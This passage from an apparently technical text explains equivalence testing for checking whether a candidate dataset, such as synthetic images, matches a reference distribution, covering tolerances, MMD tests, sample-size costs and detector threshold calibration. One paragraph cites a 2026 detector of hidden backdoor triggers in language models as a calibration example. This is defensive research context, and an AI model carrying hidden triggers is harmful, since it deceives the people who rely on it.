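An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first fixes a tolerance $\theta$, the largest difference that would be acceptable. If $D(P,Q)$ is the chosen measure of difference, the hypotheses are

$$H_0: D(P,Q)\ge\theta \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1: D(P,Q)<\theta .$$

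The null hypothesis is now that the datasets differ too much, and rejecting it is evidence that they are close. A small sample makes rejection harder, so using too little data no longer makes the candidate more likely to pass. Liu and Gandy trace the method to drug trials, where a company has to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one.

For a difference that can be positive or negative, such as a change in accuracy, the simplest version uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the change is above $-\theta$ and the other for whether it is below $+\theta$. Running both at the 5% level amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the two limits. The interval can be 90% instead of 95% because the true change can lie beyond only one of the limits.

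Suppose a classifier is 93.0% accurate on 10,000 reference images and the tolerance is one percentage point. Three invented candidates might give these results:

| Candidate images | Accuracy | 90% interval for the change, in points | Ordinary test at 5% | Within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 92.8% | −1.24 to +0.84 | No difference found | Not shown |
| 10,000 | 92.8% | −0.80 to +0.40 | No difference found | Yes |
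| 1,000,000 | 92.45% | −0.97 to −0.13 | Significant difference | Yes |

The 2,000-image candidate passes the ordinary test only because the test has little statistical power with so few images, while the million-image candidate fails even though its accuracy is almost certainly within the tolerance.

The tester has to set the tolerance before seeing the interval, since anyone can choose a limit just wide enough to contain it.

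A pass shows only that the classifier used in the test has similar accuracy on both datasets. The ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-5M did about equally well on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-5M, so the two datasets would pass with a tolerance of 1.5 points, even with only 10,000 test images from each. They would fail by a wide margin if the test used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 instead.

The same procedure works for a classifier trained to separate the datasets. Suppose the tester will tolerate an accuracy of up to 52%, and the network scores 50.6% on 20,000 held-out images. The upper end of the interval is about 51.2%, so the candidate passes. The tester can conclude that this network can't separate the datasets with 52% accuracy. A better network still might, because one network's accuracy is only a lower bound on the best accuracy any classifier could reach.

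#### Equivalence of whole distributions

Liu and Gandy extend the method from single numbers to whole distributions by using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as $D$. In their preferred version, they measure the MMD between the samples and add an allowance for sampling error. They set the allowance by resampling each dataset many times to estimate how far a sample of that size typically lies from the distribution it was drawn from. The datasets pass only if the MMD plus the allowance is below $\theta$.

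A quicker version of the test assumes that the estimated MMD is normally distributed. It approved too many mismatched datasets when the tolerance was small. It also made too many false approvals on MNIST, with ones as the reference and a mixture of ones and threes as the candidate, while the resampling version did not.

The tolerance $\theta$ is hard to choose because few people know what an MMD of 0.05 means in practice. Liu and Gandy suggest using the smallest tolerance at which two identical distributions would pass at least 80% of the time. That makes the test usable, but the tolerance then depends on the sample size and not on the application. With a quarter of the images, it would be about twice as wide. The calculation is more useful for planning, since the tester needs more images if the tolerance comes out too wide.

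A tester can also interpret the MMD by degrading reference images in a known way. If the application can tolerate blur in at most 5% of images, the tester can split the reference set in half, blur 5% of the images in one half, and use the MMD between the halves as a reasonable limit. However, this limit is based only on blur, and another kind of change with the same MMD might do more harm.

### The price of a tolerance

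Showing that two distributions are close takes more data than detecting that they are not equal. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) worked out how much more for distributions over $k$ categories. Their tester must distinguish, with high probability, pairs at distance at most $\varepsilon_1$ from pairs at distance at least $\varepsilon_2$.

If $\varepsilon_1=0$, so that the choice is between "exactly equal" and "far apart", and both distributions are known only through samples, the tester needs on the order of $k^{2/3}$ samples. If $\varepsilon_1$ is half of $\varepsilon_2$, the number rises to about $k/\log k$. These expressions leave out constant factors and treat $\varepsilon_2$ as fixed. Images described by 20 yes-or-no features fall into about a million categories, and each further feature doubles the number:

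| Yes-or-no features | Categories | Exact equality, $k^{2/3}$ | With a tolerance, $k/\log k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 million | 10,000 | 76,000 |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1.05 million | 52 million |

A tester needs only some sign of a difference to reject exact equality, but has to estimate the total difference if the test allows a tolerance. That total may consist of tiny discrepancies spread over categories that rarely appear in the sample.

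Allowing a very small tolerance doesn't require more data. Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, find the same pattern for continuous data. For $d$ noisy measurements, they ask how large the gap between "tolerated" and "too far" must be before any test can tell them apart. As the tolerance grows from zero, this gap at first stays the same, then widens until it is about $d^{1/4}$ times as large, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 10,000 features, that is a factor of ten, and shrinking the gap to its original size would take about 100 times as much data. The popular chi-squared statistic, which adds up squared deviations, stays optimal over a smaller range of tolerances than a statistic that adds up absolute deviations.

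These results cover the hardest cases, and real image features may be easier to certify. Still, the results are a good reason to certify one relevant number, such as an accuracy or a false-alarm rate, instead of a distribution over thousands of features.

### Choosing the tolerance from the use

#### More training data

Training data can differ a great deal from the reference distribution and still be useful. Sehwag and colleagues found that training on a million images from a diffusion model worked almost as well as training on CIFAR-10's own photographs, although another network could easily tell the generated images from real ones. A limit on total variation distance would have excluded the generated images.

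A candidate dataset is close enough if adding it to the training data doesn't lower accuracy on reference images by more than a chosen tolerance. To check this, a researcher can train one classifier with the candidate images and one without, then test both on the same reference images. Using the same test images makes small tolerances practical, because only the images on which the two classifiers disagree add noise to the comparison. If there are 10,000 test images and each classifier is right on 100 that the other gets wrong, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 0.14 percentage points. The researcher could then rule out a loss of more than about 0.23 points, though only for those two training runs.

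Whether a mismatch is harmful also depends on what data the model will be used on. Liu and He trained networks without labels on each of their six datasets and on an equally large mixture of all six. On YFCC images, the network trained on YFCC had a better (lower) loss than the one trained on the mixture, at 1.761 compared with 1.940. But the network trained on the mixture had the best average loss over all six test sets, at 1.871 compared with 1.912 for the best single dataset. Candidate data that differ from the reference can therefore hurt a model meant for a narrow application but help one meant for a broad range of data.

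Generated images are unlikely to bring that benefit, because a generator can reproduce the peculiarities of its training data. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model on each of their three datasets, and a classifier identified the source of the generated images 77.6% of the time, almost as often as for real images.

#### A fresh ID test set

For a test set, the tolerance should be smaller than the differences the test set has to measure. If it only has to rank classifiers, even a large shift may be acceptable, as it was with CIFAR-10.1. If it has to measure a classifier's accuracy on the reference distribution, a tolerance of half a point or one point is more sensible.

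The size of the reference set limits how strict the tolerance can be. For a classifier with 93% accuracy and 10,000 reference images, the 90% confidence interval for the accuracy difference is ±0.42 points, even with unlimited candidate images. The tolerance would have to be about 0.75 points for a perfectly matched dataset to have an 80% chance of passing. The CIFAR-10 test set is therefore too small to certify that CIFAR-5M matches to within a quarter of a point, however many synthetic images are used.

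In an OOD benchmark, the candidate images would serve as the ID data, so the detector's scores on them matter more than the classifier's accuracy. Replacing the ID images can change the AUROC by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the old and new ID scores, so differences that don't affect the scores don't matter. The detectors LogitNorm and CRAFT were only 1.2 points apart on the near-OOD sets for CIFAR-10, so a one-point shift in AUROC would make them hard to compare.

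When a candidate fails, Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether the difference is harmful. The tester has someone label the images that a dataset classifier most confidently assigns to the candidate, then measures the original model's accuracy on them. High accuracy suggests that the shift does little damage to that model, but it doesn't make the images ID in the strict sense.

#### Calibrating a detector's threshold

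Many systems set their threshold so that the detector falsely rejects 5% of ID inputs. This false-alarm rate is right only if the images used to set the threshold have the same distribution of scores as the ID images the system will receive. The total variation distance again limits the error in this rate. A distance of 2%, which corresponds to 51% accuracy, could change a false-alarm rate of 5% to between 3% and 7%.

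The table assumes that scores follow a normal distribution and that the threshold rejects 5% of the calibration images. It shows the false-alarm rate if ID images in use score slightly lower or higher on average:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Best accuracy at separating the two sets by score | False alarms if scores in use are lower | False alarms if they are higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
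| 0.1 | 52.0% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.25 | 55.0% | 8.2% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 12.6% | 1.6% |

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation is hard to see in a plot of the scores, yet it raises false alarms by more than 60%. A shift the other way reduces false alarms, but the threshold is then too low, so more OOD inputs pass.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured this effect for a detector of adversarial images. It set the threshold on 5,000 images and checked it on another 5,000 from the same test set. The false-alarm rate was 5.58%, which is compatible with 5%. The rate stayed near 5% under mild changes in brightness and contrast, but the detector flagged too many images with severe noise or pixelation. Resetting the threshold on images with the same damage brought the rate back to between 4.50% and 5.36%.

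Detectors for language models have the same problem. *SpecGuard* (2026) looks for hidden triggers by tracking how often a model accepts proposed next words. On harmless inputs, the average acceptance rate ranged from about 0.68 for news summaries to 0.83 for maths problems. The detector still separated triggered from harmless summaries with an AUROC of 0.874, but a threshold set on maths problems would be wrong for summaries. A good AUROC on the candidate data is not evidence that a threshold set on other data will work there.

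A large candidate dataset reduces one source of error and may add another. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a guarantee for thresholds set on $m$ independent images from the right distribution. If the target rate is $q$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true false-alarm rate is at most

$$q+\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a target rate of 5% and 95% confidence, the upper limit on the actual rate is 9.3% with 1,000 images, 6.4% with 10,000 and 5.06% with six million. These limits are cautious, since with 10,000 real images the rate will usually be within about 0.4 percentage points of 5%. Six million synthetic images are better than 10,000 real ones only if their mismatch with the real data changes the rate by less than about 0.4 points.

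A researcher can check directly whether a candidate dataset is close enough by setting the detector's threshold on the candidate images and counting false alarms on held-out reference images. Suppose the acceptable false-alarm rate is 4% to 6%, and the detector rejects 530 of 10,000 reference images. The 90% interval for the rate is about 4.9% to 5.7%, which falls within the acceptable range, so the candidate passes for that detector and threshold.

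With 10,000 reference images, though, the researcher could have set a 5% threshold without the candidate dataset. There is more reason to want extra data for a strict target such as 0.1%, because only about ten of the reference images fall below that threshold and the rejection rate is typically off by about a third. With CIFAR-5M, about 6,000 images would fall below it. But if just 0.1% of the synthetic images are malformed and score lower than any real photograph, they account for all the images below the threshold, and it rejects no real images.
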